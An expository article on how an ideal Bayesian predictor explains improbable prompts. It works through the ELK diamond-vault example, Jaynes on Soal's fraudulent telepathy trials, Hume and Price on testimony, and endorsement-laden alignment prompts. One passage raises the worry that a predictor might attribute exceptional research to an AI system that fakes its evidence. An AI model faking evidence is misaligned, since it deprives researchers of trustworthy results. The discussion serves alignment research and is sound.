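# Improbable conditionals and the explanations a Bayesian predictor infers for them

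## Predictors, prompts and hidden causes

A predictor is a model whose only purpose is to give accurate probabilities for some observations, given others. A weather model that estimates the chance of rain tomorrow from today's pressure readings is a narrow predictor. A language model that has so far learned only to continue text is a very broad one, since people write about nearly everything. A predictor's conditional is whatever it must take as given. For a language model, this is usually a prompt, the text that a person supplies and the model continues.

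Some conditionals describe things that almost never happen, such as a coin landing heads a hundred times in a row. The predictor must take the event as given, so it infers circumstances that would have made the event likely. A hundred heads, for example, suggest that the coin has two heads. The inferred circumstances may be far from what the prompt's author had in mind. Probability theorists studied such inferences long before language models existed. They became a practical concern in 2022 and 2023, when AI safety researchers proposed getting safe research from predictors by prompting them with the beginnings of documents that competent people might have written.

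### The camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) works out one such proposal at length. Its account of what a predictor does starts from a thought experiment about a literal camera in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines a diamond in a vault and an AI system that operates the vault's defences. Part of that system is a predictor that takes the camera's footage so far and a sequence of actions the defences could carry out, and predicts what the camera will show next.

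The predictor only has to predict the footage, but to do so correctly it must keep track of hidden states, which are things that never appear in the footage, such as a thief in the corridor or a screen hung in front of the lens. Christiano and colleagues modelled the predictor as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The predictor fixes the variables it is given, which are the first part of the video and the planned actions. It then computes the joint probability distribution of all the other variables, conditional on those two, and from that takes the distribution for the second part of the video. If the diamond will stay on screen because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the joint distribution has to include the tampering, or the prediction would be wrong.

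Hubinger and colleagues extended the word "camera" to any process by which the world becomes the model's data. A language model's camera has several steps. People write about some of what happens, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers collect it, filter it and split it into short units of text for training. An accurate predictor therefore needs to model these steps as well as the world, because the same event leaves different traces depending on who writes about it and which websites the developers keep. Training documents, unlike video frames, do not arrive in chronological order, so the date of a text is another hidden state that a language model has to estimate. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that the predictor chooses each output only for its accuracy, and never chooses an early output because it would make later ones easier to predict.

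### Prompts as conditionals

On this account, prompting a language model means conditioning on a string of text having come through the camera. The model then has to work backwards from the text to the states of the world that most probably produced it, and forwards from those states to the next words. Hubinger and colleagues call the backward step back inference. Reasoning from later events to earlier ones involves no paradox. If someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably in the ground yesterday. Back inference also lets a user get at information that the prompt leaves out. Given a record of a researcher starting a project and a request for one from a year later, the model has to estimate what the researcher did in between.

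Small changes to a prompt can change the hidden states a predictor infers a good deal. In one trial, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, only a title that promised a full solution to the AI alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend. The continuation began with the remark that no single solution exists and went on in generalities, as most essays with such a title would. When the prompt marked the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and his co-authors worked, the continuation was presented as a full solution, and documents with that label do come from a different sort of writer. The trial is only suggestive, because GPT-3.5 had been trained further after it learned to continue text, and a document that claims a solution need not contain the model's best attempt at one.

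Their clearest example of back inference concerns the first author. Suppose a model is conditioned on a record of Evan Hubinger moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model that knows a great deal about him would rule this out, because he grew up in the Bay Area. It might infer an earthquake instead, since earthquakes are among the few causes that even a very good predictor could not have foreseen. More knowledge leads to a more dramatic explanation because a better predictor finds departures from the ordinary course of things less probable, and so gives more weight to the causes it could not rule out.

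A prompt can only supply what Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional, which conditions on what a record shows rather than on the world behind it. A user can condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there. Similarly, a user can put the words "New York Times" at the head of an article, but cannot condition on the article having appeared on the newspaper's website. Developers could help by training a model on text that carries its web address and date, but the address would be another observation that somebody might have faked.

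In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a research website, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues described the Bayes net and back inference as conceptual aids and did not expect a model to carry out either one mechanically. Christiano and colleagues expected real models to reason messily, with shortcuts and heuristics, but thought that something similar to inference in a Bayes net would probably be part of it. Experiments are needed to find out what trained language models actually do. The arithmetic below describes an ideal predictor, against which real ones can be measured.

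### Weighing the explanations

The weighing follows Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change belief. In its odds form, to follow the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, it comes to a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds compare two explanations before the observation, and the posterior odds compare them after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other. If one explanation starts out five times as probable as another but makes the observation only a hundredth as likely, it ends up a twentieth as probable.

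For improbable prompts the two sides of the comparison have names. The ordinary explanation is the set of hidden circumstances the writer of the prompt had in mind, such as people doing the research that the prompt describes. A rival explanation is any other set of hidden circumstances that would produce the same observation, such as fraud or a joke. Let n be the prior probability of the ordinary explanation and c the probability of the observation if that explanation is true. The rivals together have the remaining prior probability, 1 - n. Let s be the spoofing probability, the chance that a rival explanation, if true, would produce exactly this observation. The prior odds are n to 1 - n and the likelihood ratio is c to s, so the posterior odds are nc to (1 - n)s. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a / (a + b), which gives the posterior weight of the ordinary explanation:

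nc / (nc + (1 - n)s)

If there are several rival explanations, s is the average of their spoofing probabilities, weighted by their prior probabilities. The formula requires n and 1 - n to together cover every possibility, but the odds between any two named explanations stay correct whatever else might be true.

Improbability can enter the formula through n or c, but only their product matters. A rare circumstance that makes the observation certain can be as good an explanation as a common circumstance that seldom produces it. A small nc is informative only when compared with (1 - n)s.

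The Bay Area example shows both, with invented numbers. Suppose a typical researcher has a one in a hundred chance of leaving within the year to go home, and a one in ten thousand chance of leaving because of an earthquake. If a record shows that he left, homesickness is a hundred times more likely than an earthquake to be the reason. Now suppose the predictor learns that he already lives where he grew up, which lowers his chance of leaving to go home to one in a million. Given the same record, an earthquake is now a hundred times more likely than homesickness to be the reason, although the chance of an earthquake has not changed.

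A change in the rival explanations can have the same effect. Hubinger and colleagues compare a record of an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 with one in 2022. Even if the moves were identical, the most likely source in 1990 was a pair of exceptional human players, while by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. They worry that a prompt describing research beyond what people would normally produce might likewise lead a predictor to attribute the research to an AI system, perhaps one that fakes its evidence.

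### The vault, with numbers

Christiano and colleagues give no figures for their vault example, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the diamond survives one in a thousand break-ins, and the thief gets away with it in the rest. One successful thief in a hundred leaves a false image behind, for instance by propping a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. Now suppose a break-in has taken place and the camera still shows the diamond.

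Out of 100,000 break-ins, the diamond survives 100, and the camera shows it in all of those. Thieves take it in the other 99,900 and leave a false image in 999 of them. The camera therefore shows a diamond 1,099 times, and only 100 of those diamonds are real. In the formula, n is 0.001, c is 1 and s is 0.01, so the posterior weight of the ordinary explanation is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999), or about 9 percent, and the odds are about ten to one in favour of a false image.

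This holds even though false images are rare. Ninety-nine in a hundred successful thieves leave the pedestal visibly empty, and the observation rules out all of those cases. Two unlikely explanations remain, and the more probable one gets most of the probability. This also affects how the predictor continues the record. If the owner opens the vault next, an accurate predictor assigns a probability of about 10/11 to the owner finding nothing there.

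Other rival explanations add to s. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later note on the same problem, includes the possibility that a thief replaces the real diamond with a fake. If one in five hundred successful thieves did this, in addition to those who tamper with the camera, s would rise from 0.01 to 0.012 and the odds against the real diamond would rise to about twelve to one.

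The example took the break-in as an established fact, but an observation conditional cannot supply that fact. A predictor would instead have something like an alarm log. Suppose that burglars strike on one night in ten thousand and always set off the alarm, and that the alarm also goes off by mistake on one quiet night in a thousand. After an alarm, a false alarm is about ten times as probable as a burglary. Given the camera picture as well, it is about a thousand times as probable that the diamond is really there as that the image is false. Most of the cases in which the diamond is there are quiet nights with a faulty alarm. The user who wrote "the alarm went off, and the camera still shows the diamond" may have meant a story about a foiled robbery, but on these figures a foiled robbery has a probability of about one in ten thousand, so the predictor's best guess is that there was no break-in.

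### Why improbability alone moves nothing

A predictor should not turn to strange explanations merely because a prompt is improbable. Any particular sequence of 100 flips of a fair coin has a probability of one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30, whether it is a jumble of heads and tails or a hundred heads. Yet someone who sees a hundred heads can be practically certain that the coin is not fair, while someone who sees the jumble learns nothing about it.

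The difference lies in s. Suppose one coin in a million has two heads. Such a coin produces a hundred heads every time, so the rival's side of the comparison is one in a million, against one in 2^100 for a fair coin. The two-headed coin is therefore favored by a factor of about 10^24. A two-headed coin cannot produce the jumble, so the jumble rules it out.

A doubter could still explain the jumble with what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the "sure-thing hypothesis". As Schiffels (2017) explains it, this is the hypothesis that exactly these results, in exactly this order, were bound to occur, so the data have a probability of 1. That probability is 2^100 times what the fair coin gives, whatever the data, but the hypothesis has a tiny prior because each of the 2^100 possible sequences has its own sure-thing hypothesis. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a trickster fixed the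 flips in advance, with no preference among sequences. The chance that the trickster fixed this particular sequence is then one in a million multiplied by one in 2^100. The fair coin also produces this sequence with a probability of one in 2^100, so the factor cancels and the odds stay at a million to one for the fair coin. The factor doesn't cancel for a hundred heads, because a trickster is more likely to choose that sequence than a typical jumble.

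Improbability is convenient to measure in bits. An event with probability p has an improbability of log2(1/p) bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. A particular result of one fair coin flip has one bit of improbability, a particular sequence of a hundred flips has a hundred, and a one-in-a-thousand event has about ten. Arbital's online entry *Bayes' rule* explains that logarithms are used because they turn the rule's multiplications into additions. In the vault, the diamond's survival comes to about 10 bits and the false image to 6.6, and the gap of 3.3 bits corresponds to the ten-to-one odds. For the hundred heads, the fair coin comes to 100 bits and the two-headed coin to 20, a gap of 80. For the jumble, the fair coin comes to 100 and the trickster to 120. A predictor shifts its weight between explanations according to these gaps, not according to how improbable any one explanation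 is.

The improbability of an outcome can be almost arbitrary, since it depends on how fully someone describes what happened. Schiffels calculates that 55 heads in 100 fair flips has a probability of about 0.048, which is 4.4 bits of improbability. Specifying the order of the same flips raises this to 100 bits.

Bridge provides a real example. Science News Letter's *Thirteen Spades* (1935) gave the chance that a player is dealt all thirteen spades as one in 635,013,559,600, or about 39 bits. Every other specific hand is equally improbable, and players pick up such hands all evening without remark. Newspapers of the time reported perfect hands several times a year, although ten million Americans each playing twenty hands a day would have needed more than eight years to produce one. Science News Letter was willing to attribute 80 or even 90 percent of the stories to hoaxes. Reports that all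 four players received complete suits are even harder to believe. Glassman, in *(52!)/(13!)^4*, lists eight such stories printed between 1929 and 2011 and puts the odds against a deal like this at about 2.2 × 10^27 to one, or 91 bits. He concludes that either somebody made the stories up or the decks were stacked. Even if only one deal in a trillion came from a deck stacked this way, stacking would still be a more probable explanation than chance, by 51 bits.

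Psychologists have proposed that human surprise follows the same logic. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, argued that people's intuitions about chance look much less irrational if they are treated as judgments about the process that produced the data rather than about how likely the data were. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, likewise defined a surprising observation as one that undermines an existing model and implies a different cause.

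Length and detail in a prompt are harmless in themselves. Any full page of prose, even a dull one, is far less probable word for word than a hundred heads in a row, but a predictor can continue it without inferring fraud or trickery, because a fraudster would have been no more likely than an honest author to write those particular words. A single short line reporting a spectacular result may be far more probable than that page and still shift nearly all the predictor's probability to fraud, if a fraudster would be much more likely than an honest author to write it.

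## The Soal telepathy trials and the suspicion of fraud

The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a real case in which a spectacular result pointed to fraud. The report came from Samuel George Soal, a mathematics lecturer at London University who tested people for telepathy in the 1940s. Jaynes discusses it in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. He begins by saying that he was not present and cannot say whether the experiment happened as described. He could take as given only that Soal and his co-worker Frederick Bateman had reported it in a 1954 book, so he had an observation conditional.

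### The scores

Soal tested Gloria Stewart with much the same routine he had worked out with an earlier subject, Basil Shackleton. *Samuel George Soal*, an article in the Psi Encyclopedia, an online reference work on psychical research, describes the routine. Soal prepared a list of digits from 1 to 5, supposedly in random order. For each guess, an experimenter held up the next digit at an opening in a screen. The "agent", whose thoughts the guesser was meant to read, sat behind the screen with five picture cards she had shuffled herself. The digit indicated which card was the target. The guesser, in the next room, wrote down a guess at the picture, and the experimenters later converted the guesses into digits and counted the matches. In the sessions with Stewart, Soal himself usually held the list.

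With five cards, a guesser without special powers should be right one time in five. Jaynes took Stewart's totals from the book, which gave 37,100 guesses and 9,410 hits. Chance alone would give about 7,420 hits, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average by chance) of 77. Her hit rate was 25.4 percent instead of 20, which over so many guesses puts her total 25.8 standard deviations above the average. The probability of getting exactly 9,410 hits by chance is roughly 10^-139, or about 460 bits of improbability.

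Every exact total is improbable, and even 7,420, the number of hits expected by chance, would come up only about once in 200 such experiments. Jaynes therefore asked how probable the data would be if Stewart were telepathic. He chose the version of telepathy that best fits the data, a steady 25.4 percent chance of being right, which gives 9,410 hits a probability of about 0.005. The likelihood ratio of telepathy to chance is then roughly 10^136.

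Choosing the rate after seeing the score favors telepathy, but correcting for this makes little difference. If telepathy made every total from 0 to 37,100 equally likely, the ratio would fall by a factor of about 180, to roughly 10^134. The Psi Encyclopedia gives a smaller count for Stewart, over 33,000 guesses with 25 percent right, which would lower the ratio to around 10^106. Jaynes warned that his calculation ignored correlations between guesses. Someone who has beaten chance for several hundred trials, for whatever reason, will probably go on beating it. He thought allowing for this would change the figures but not the general conclusion.

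### Telepathy against deception

Jaynes put his own prior for telepathy at -100 decibels, or odds of one to ten billion, since every ten decibels is a factor of ten. He used a method from the statistician I. J. Good, which is to pretend that telepathy and chance are the only possibilities, imagine a result that would leave you undecided between them, and calculate backwards to the prior. For example, someone who would be undecided after watching a stranger correctly guess ten random digits in a row must have started with odds of about one to ten billion.

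If chance and telepathy were the only explanations, a likelihood ratio of 10^136 would have outweighed even so small a prior, and Jaynes would have had odds of about 10^126 to one in favour of telepathy. However, the report could have had other causes. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, or Stewart might have used a little mirror to make fun of the experimenters. The experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the whole experiment. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anybody meant to deceive, and guessed that one could think of about a hundred that were not too far-fetched. He assumed that deception could produce the reported data about as easily as real telepathy could.

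To see the effect, suppose that deception has a prior of one in a thousand. Multiplying priors by likelihoods, as for the vault, gives three weights:

- telepathy: 10^-10 × 0.005 = 5 × 10^-13
- deception: 10^-3 × 0.005 = 5 × 10^-6
- chance: about 1 × 10^-139 = 10^-139

Dividing each weight by the total gives telepathy a probability of one in ten million and deception nearly all the rest. The data eliminated chance but left the ratio between telepathy and deception unchanged. Counting both the prior and the score, chance takes 460 bits, telepathy about 41 and deception about 18. Before the data, a one-in-a-thousand possibility of deception was hardly worth mentioning, because chance seemed a good explanation of anything that might happen.

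The result depends on how the prior for deception compares with the prior for telepathy. In the table, the prior for telepathy stays at one in ten billion and only the prior for deception changes.

| Prior for deception | Telepathy after the data | Deception after the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | nearly certain |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 99% |
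| 1 in 10 billion | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1% short of certain | 1% |
| 0 | certain to within about 1 in 10^126 | 0 |

The conclusion changes where telepathy and deception have equal priors. Splitting deception into a hundred schemes does not move this point, because only their total prior matters, and a hundred schemes with a prior of one in 100,000 each still add up to one in a thousand.

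Jaynes's assumption that deception explains the score as well as telepathy does is questionable, because a cheat could have aimed for a different score. If a cheat was equally likely to produce any total, while telepathy keeps the success rate that best fits the score, the odds against telepathy at the top of the table fall from ten million to one to about 57,000 to one. The crossover moves to a prior for deception of about one in 55 million. This comparison favors telepathy, because nobody had predicted 25.4 percent in advance either.

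In the formula used for the vault, telepathy replaces the ordinary explanation because it is the explanation Soal and Bateman had in mind. Twice as many guesses at the same hit rate would have made chance vastly less probable but left the odds between telepathy and deception unchanged. Jaynes concluded that, to persuade readers, advocates of telepathy have to reduce the total probability of deception, by every mechanism, below that of telepathy.

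### One report, two opinions

Two people can read the same report, reason without error and end up further apart than they started. Suppose both give telepathy a prior of one in ten billion, but one gives deception a prior of one in a thousand and the other gives it one in a trillion. Before they read Soal's figures, they agree that telepathy is almost certainly not real. Afterwards, the first gives telepathy a probability of one in ten million, while the second gives it 99 percent. They disagree entirely because of their different opinions of Soal and his colleagues, which neither had any reason to mention beforehand.

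Jaynes wrote that evidence of this kind has the opposite effect on sceptics from the one intended. In the simple model with three explanations, this is only loosely true. The first reader's probability for telepathy rises a thousandfold because the data eliminate chance, but it remains negligible, while the probability of deception rises from one in a thousand to near certainty. A report lowers belief in its own claim only if the report is more probable when the claim is false than when it is true.

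Jaynes had experienced this. He and G. L. Bretthorst had developed a Bayesian method for estimating the frequencies in signals such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance, which chemists use to study molecules. Its resolution was orders of magnitude better than that of the earlier technique. Jaynes thought that colleagues would have believed a claim of a 50 percent improvement at once. They didn't believe the real figure, because they considered it more probable that the two were charlatans than that any new method could be so good.

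Such a claim can move two colleagues in opposite directions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that both give a 50 percent probability to the new method being better than the old, nearly all of it for a modest improvement and only 0.0001 for an improvement by orders of magnitude. The first colleague thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that the authors are charlatans with a worthless method, and the second thinks it is one in a million. Honest authors would report a huge improvement only if they had found one, whereas half of all charlatans would claim one. The claim therefore rules out a modest improvement, which accounted for nearly all of the 50 percent. The first colleague's probability that the method is better drops to about 2 percent, because the probability of a real huge improvement is 0.0001 and that of a charlatan claiming one is 0.005. The second colleague's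 rises to 99.5 percent.

Jaynes concluded more generally that "a person may tell the truth and not be believed", even when the doubters reason consistently. He credited Laplace with seeing, two centuries ago, that people who tell of miracles make their own error or dishonesty seem more probable to educated listeners, though they often strengthen the belief of others. Jaynes and Bretthorst overcame disbelief in their own method by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could test the method on data of their choosing. A charlatan would have been unlikely to do this, and the method gained acceptance.

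### What the score sheets revealed

Jaynes mentioned further evidence for deception and cited two critical books, from 1980 and 1985. But the main exposures up to that time concerned Shackleton, while Jaynes had analysed Stewart's score.

Soal had tested Shackleton in 40 sittings, with witnesses, and had posted handwritten copies of the score sheets to C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher. *S.G. Soal* (Scott, 1988) describes how critics dismantled the results, drawing partly on Scott's own experience. In 1956, Soal admitted that he had lost the original records. In 1960, under pressure from sceptics, he published an accusation that he had long suppressed by threatening a libel action. Gretl Albert, who had served as an agent, had reported seeing him change ones into fours and fives on a score sheet. If he did this to turn misses into hits, the sheets should have too few ones and too many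 hits on fours and fives. Scott and P. Haskell tested the records for this pattern in 1973 and found strong statistical evidence of it in three sittings, including the one at which Albert said she had seen the changes. The alterations could account for all of the apparent telepathy in those three sittings, but not in the other 37.

In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick published a more general finding. Using a computer and Broad's copies, she discovered that Soal's supposedly random digits contained long runs, of up to 25 digits, that he had already used elsewhere. Some of the repeated runs had an extra digit in the middle, and the extra digits were nearly always hits. She proposed that Soal had left gaps in his lists, or digits that were easy to alter, and had filled in or altered them once he knew the guesses. Honest copying mistakes might also have inserted digits, but those digits wouldn't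 have matched Shackleton's guesses so often.

Much later, in 2000, Donald West, a researcher at the Society for Psychical Research, asked Markwick to help him examine the records of Stewart's trials in the society's archive. The result appeared in the society's *Proceedings* in 2018, twenty years after Jaynes died. The society's *Dr Soal* announces the result, and the Psi Encyclopedia summarises the evidence.

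Most of the surviving score sheets, and nearly all of the guess sheets, were altered copies. Soal had ordered printed forms in batches as the work went on, but the copies were all on forms from a single batch. Many had faint dents from the digits written on the previous sheet, and a forensic laboratory made these clearer. Soal had evidently written the sheets one after another on the same pad. He had sometimes begun a date from the 1940s with "50". Some of the witnesses' signatures were crude imitations, and when Bateman saw a copy that bore his name, he said the signature was forged.

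The few originals contained two kinds of alteration. The first was crude and left the score unchanged. The target lists had too few doubles (the same digit twice in a row), so Soal had overwritten digits to add some. The second was subtler and mattered more. Markwick noticed odd ink or alignment in some of the digits that counted as hits, and West could independently pick out the same digits. Markwick suggested that Soal had substituted his own guess sheets, with guesses that matched places in his lists where he had left the digits faint or easy to change. This suggestion is more speculative than the claim of copying, which has very strong physical evidence. It relies on two people's judgment of small irregularities and on the resemblance to what Soal had done with Shackleton.

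One set of Stewart's results shows no such signs. In four sessions she guessed in Antwerp while the agents sat in London, and her scores were again far above chance. The sheets appear to be originals. But Stewart posted her guesses to Soal, who then took them to Bateman, apparently unopened, so Soal could have opened the envelopes and adjusted his lists. Nobody has shown that he did. The case against these sessions rests on that opportunity and on what Soal did elsewhere, which justify a much higher prior on deception than Jaynes needed.

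This evidence fits Jaynes's verdict and suggests that the deceiver was probably Soal rather than Stewart using a small mirror. It does not establish what the prior should have been in 1954, because one exposed fraud is weak evidence of how common fraud is.

### Whether anything could move the sceptic

One objection to Jaynes's reasoning is that a sceptic can always think up another form of deception. If the experimenters search the room for mirrors, the sceptic can suspect a bribed witness or, if they replace the witness, a forged record. Each new suspicion explains the score as well as telepathy does, so it seems that no experiment could ever change the sceptic's mind.

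Some sceptics could not be persuaded by any evidence, but for a different reason. *How sure are we?* (2018), an introduction to statistical inference, gives the example of someone who is certain that telepathy is impossible and must therefore attribute any score to chance, however long the experiment. Her prior for telepathy is zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Jaynes's prior was one in ten billion, and he insisted that his disbelief did not come from ruling telepathy out at the start.

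A sceptic who starts with a small prior for deception cannot raise it by inventing more suspicions. The probabilities of mutually exclusive explanations cannot add up to more than one, so an endless list of deceptions must share a limited total, and most of them must have very small priors. If the total is one in a thousand and the experimenters rule out schemes that account for nine-tenths of it, one in 10,000 remains. A sceptic who then thinks of a new scheme and gives it the full one in a thousand has changed the prior after seeing the evidence. A scheme made to fit the results in every detail is another sure-thing hypothesis, and its close fit is offset by a tiny prior.

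Specific accusations also have checkable consequences. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) explains that Bayes' rule needs no separate procedure for refuting a hypothesis, because one that gives a low probability to what turns up becomes less probable automatically. Suppose, for example, that Stewart guessed at random in columns of 25 and Soal threw away every column with fewer than five hits. The remaining columns would average 25.4 percent, which is her reported rate, and he would have needed only about 64,000 guesses in all to end up with 37,100. This explains the total as well as telepathy does, but it also implies that no column in the records has four hits or fewer. A single such column would rule out this strict selection, though it might not rule out a less consistent one.

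Some of the hypotheses proposed by Soal's critics did fail in this way. As Scott recounts, C. E. M. Hansel proposed in the 1950s that the agents had cheated by substituting cards. Some features of the data seemed to support him, but Soal showed that the idea could not explain all of the results. Albert's accusation did better because it correctly predicted a pattern in particular digits, and Markwick's explanation accounted for still more of the data. Scott thought that the parapsychologists were the ones who would not change their minds. Nearly all of those who commented on the 1973 analysis rejected it. After 1978 they mostly conceded that Soal had cheated, but they continued to believe in telepathy because of other experiments.

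The objection still has some force against a vague suspicion that somebody cheated somehow. That suspicion predicts very little, so hardly any evidence counts against it, and no single laboratory could lower its probability below one in ten billion. Four laboratories could, if each had a one in a thousand chance of deception and their deceptions were independent, since the chance of all four would be one in a trillion. Evidence that a deceiver would struggle to supply could also lower it enough. Educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. In 1803 a fall at L'Aigle, in Normandy, left fragments that Jean-Baptiste Biot and other French scientists could study, and Laplace was among those who changed their minds.

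## A prompt with many endorsements and the chance of a hoax

Four laboratories could overcome doubts about telepathy only if any deceptions were independent, and the same condition limits what a prompt's author can gain by adding endorsements. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a prompt titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)". Someone might write it in the hope that a predictor will continue with excellent alignment research. But the title would also suit an April Fools' Day post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and a predictor that infers a joke will continue with jokes. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a minor challenge because a parody is useless rather than dangerous.

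Their remedy is to condition on more observations. The prompt could show that the textbook was online on several days and wasn't posted on April 1. It could add technical analysis from other sources, articles from reliable news outlets, and signed testimonials from alignment researchers confirming that the solution is valid. If the developers had trained the model on text labelled with its source and date, the prompt could include that label too. They expect "getting more cameras" to solve the problem in the long run.

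Each of these observations rules out some explanations. For example, a post seen in May can't be an April Fools' joke that its author deleted on April 2. But a hoaxer can leave a post up, and a novelist can invent the textbook, the news coverage and the testimonials. If all the endorsements appear in one document, one person may have written them all.

### When one hoax can supply every endorsement

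Suppose the prior probability that a definitive textbook exists is one in a million. Every researcher would endorse it if it existed, and if it didn't, each would have an independent one in ten chance of endorsing a worthless book by mistake. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that the definitive textbook exists by ten, so six endorsements bring the odds to about even.

Now suppose that, if there is no such book, a single hoax supplies all the endorsements with probability h = 1/10,000, however many the prompt contains. Adding endorsements cannot reduce this part of the spoofing probability. The likelihood ratio between the book and the alternatives therefore cannot exceed 1/h, or 10,000, so prior odds of one to a million become at most one to a hundred.

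| Endorsements | Probability of a real book, no hoax possible | Probability of a real book, h = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 0.98% |
| 8 | 99% | 0.99% |
| 20 | nearly certain | 0.99% |

The first few endorsements are nearly as strong evidence as they seem, because honest mistakes are still more common than hoaxes. By the sixth, a hoax is a hundred times more probable than six independent mistakes, and further endorsements add little evidence because a hoax would have supplied them anyway. The book's improbability is about 20 bits and the hoax's is about 13, and endorsements that a hoaxer can fake cannot close that gap.

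The book becomes more probable than the hoax only if its prior is above h. Every rival explanation has such a threshold, which can be called the improbability floor. When a conditional's probability is below the floor, the rival is more likely than the ordinary explanation. For this hoax the floor is one in ten thousand, and the textbook's prior is a hundred times lower.

### Hume's test and Price's witnesses

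David Hume compared the same two quantities in "Of Miracles", a chapter of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event it reports. For the textbook, this means h must be smaller than the textbook's prior. Hume thought that no testimony for a miracle had ever met this standard. Millican notes in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"* (2024) that it is still controversial how to interpret Hume's argument and whether it succeeds.

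An early reply came from Richard Price, the minister and mathematician who prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication after Bayes died. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price wrote roughly half of the essay himself, including all the numerical examples, and took on the work to refute Hume. He did not state this motive in 1763 but made it plain in 1767 in *Four Dissertations*, where he argued that Hume had underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses. The middle column of the table supports his argument. Six witnesses who each go wrong one time in ten bring a million-to-one event to even odds, and two more make it almost certain.

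Later critics of Hume gave the example of a lottery in which a million people hold one ticket each. A newspaper that names the wrong winner one time in a hundred reports that Smith has won. An error is ten thousand times more probable than a win for Smith, but readers are right to believe the report, because a newspaper that errs could name any of 999,999 losers. The chance that it errs and names Smith is only about one in a hundred million, so the odds are 99 to one that Smith won.

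Hume's test gives the right answer here if "its falsehood" means the falsehood of this exact report, and not newspaper errors in general. This is the same distinction as between a hundred heads and a jumble of coin flips. If Smith instead works at the newspaper and has a one in ten thousand chance of slipping his own name into the results when he has lost, the odds that he won fall to about one to a hundred, the same as for the textbook with unlimited endorsements. An April Fools' joker is more like this Smith than like a careless typesetter, because a joker would choose to write about a definitive solution with glowing endorsements.

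### Unanimous witnesses

Price's argument depends on the witnesses being independent. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated what happens if there is a small chance that they are not. In one example, witnesses to a crime try to pick out the culprit from an identity parade of one suspect and several people who are not under suspicion.

Gunn and colleagues took their error rates from an experiment with a simulated crime. Witnesses identified the culprit 52 percent of the time if he was present. If he was absent, 80 percent of witnesses chose somebody. Since the parade had six people, the researchers put the chance that a witness would choose an innocent suspect at about 13 percent. They gave the suspect a 50 percent prior probability of guilt. Then they added a small chance that the police had run the parade badly, for instance by choosing people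 who looked nothing like the culprit's description. In such a parade, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, whether or not he is guilty. The table applies their model to suspects whom every witness identified.

| Witnesses, all in agreement | Guilt, if no parade is biased | Guilt, if 1 in 10,000 is biased | Guilt, if 1 in 100 is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
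| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | nearly certain | 97.7% | 59% |
| 20 | nearly certain | 54% | 50% |

If one parade in a hundred is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. If only one in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, but ten still provide weaker evidence than three. The failure rate and the 90 percent figure are assumptions, though Gunn and colleagues suspect that real parades go wrong more than one time in a hundred. They also treat bias as all or nothing, although real bias comes in degrees.

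Confidence in the suspect's guilt falls because honest witnesses are unreliable. Ten of them would all pick out a guilty man only about once in 700 parades, while ten witnesses at a biased parade would all pick the suspect about one time in three. If one parade in a hundred is biased, ten identifications make it 83 percent likely that this one was. Identifications at a biased parade are not evidence of guilt, so the probability of guilt falls back toward the original 50 percent.

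More endorsements can also make the textbook less probable. Alignment researchers often disagree, so suppose that each would endorse even a real definitive textbook only half the time. With the other numbers unchanged, four endorsements and no refusals raise the book's probability to about one in 3,200, but ten lower it again to about one in 100,000. Some dissent in the prompt should therefore help, although a hoaxer who knows about this effect can invent a few critics. Gunn and colleagues describe a similar rule in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where 23 judges heard ordinary capital cases and acquitted a defendant whom all 23 found guilty. On the figures Gunn and colleagues chose, with one trial in a hundred biased, guilt is more than 99.9 percent probable after 18 guilty votes out of 23, but only about 59 percent probable after 23 out of 23. Judges confer, however, so their votes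 are not really independent.

### Lowering the chance of a hoax

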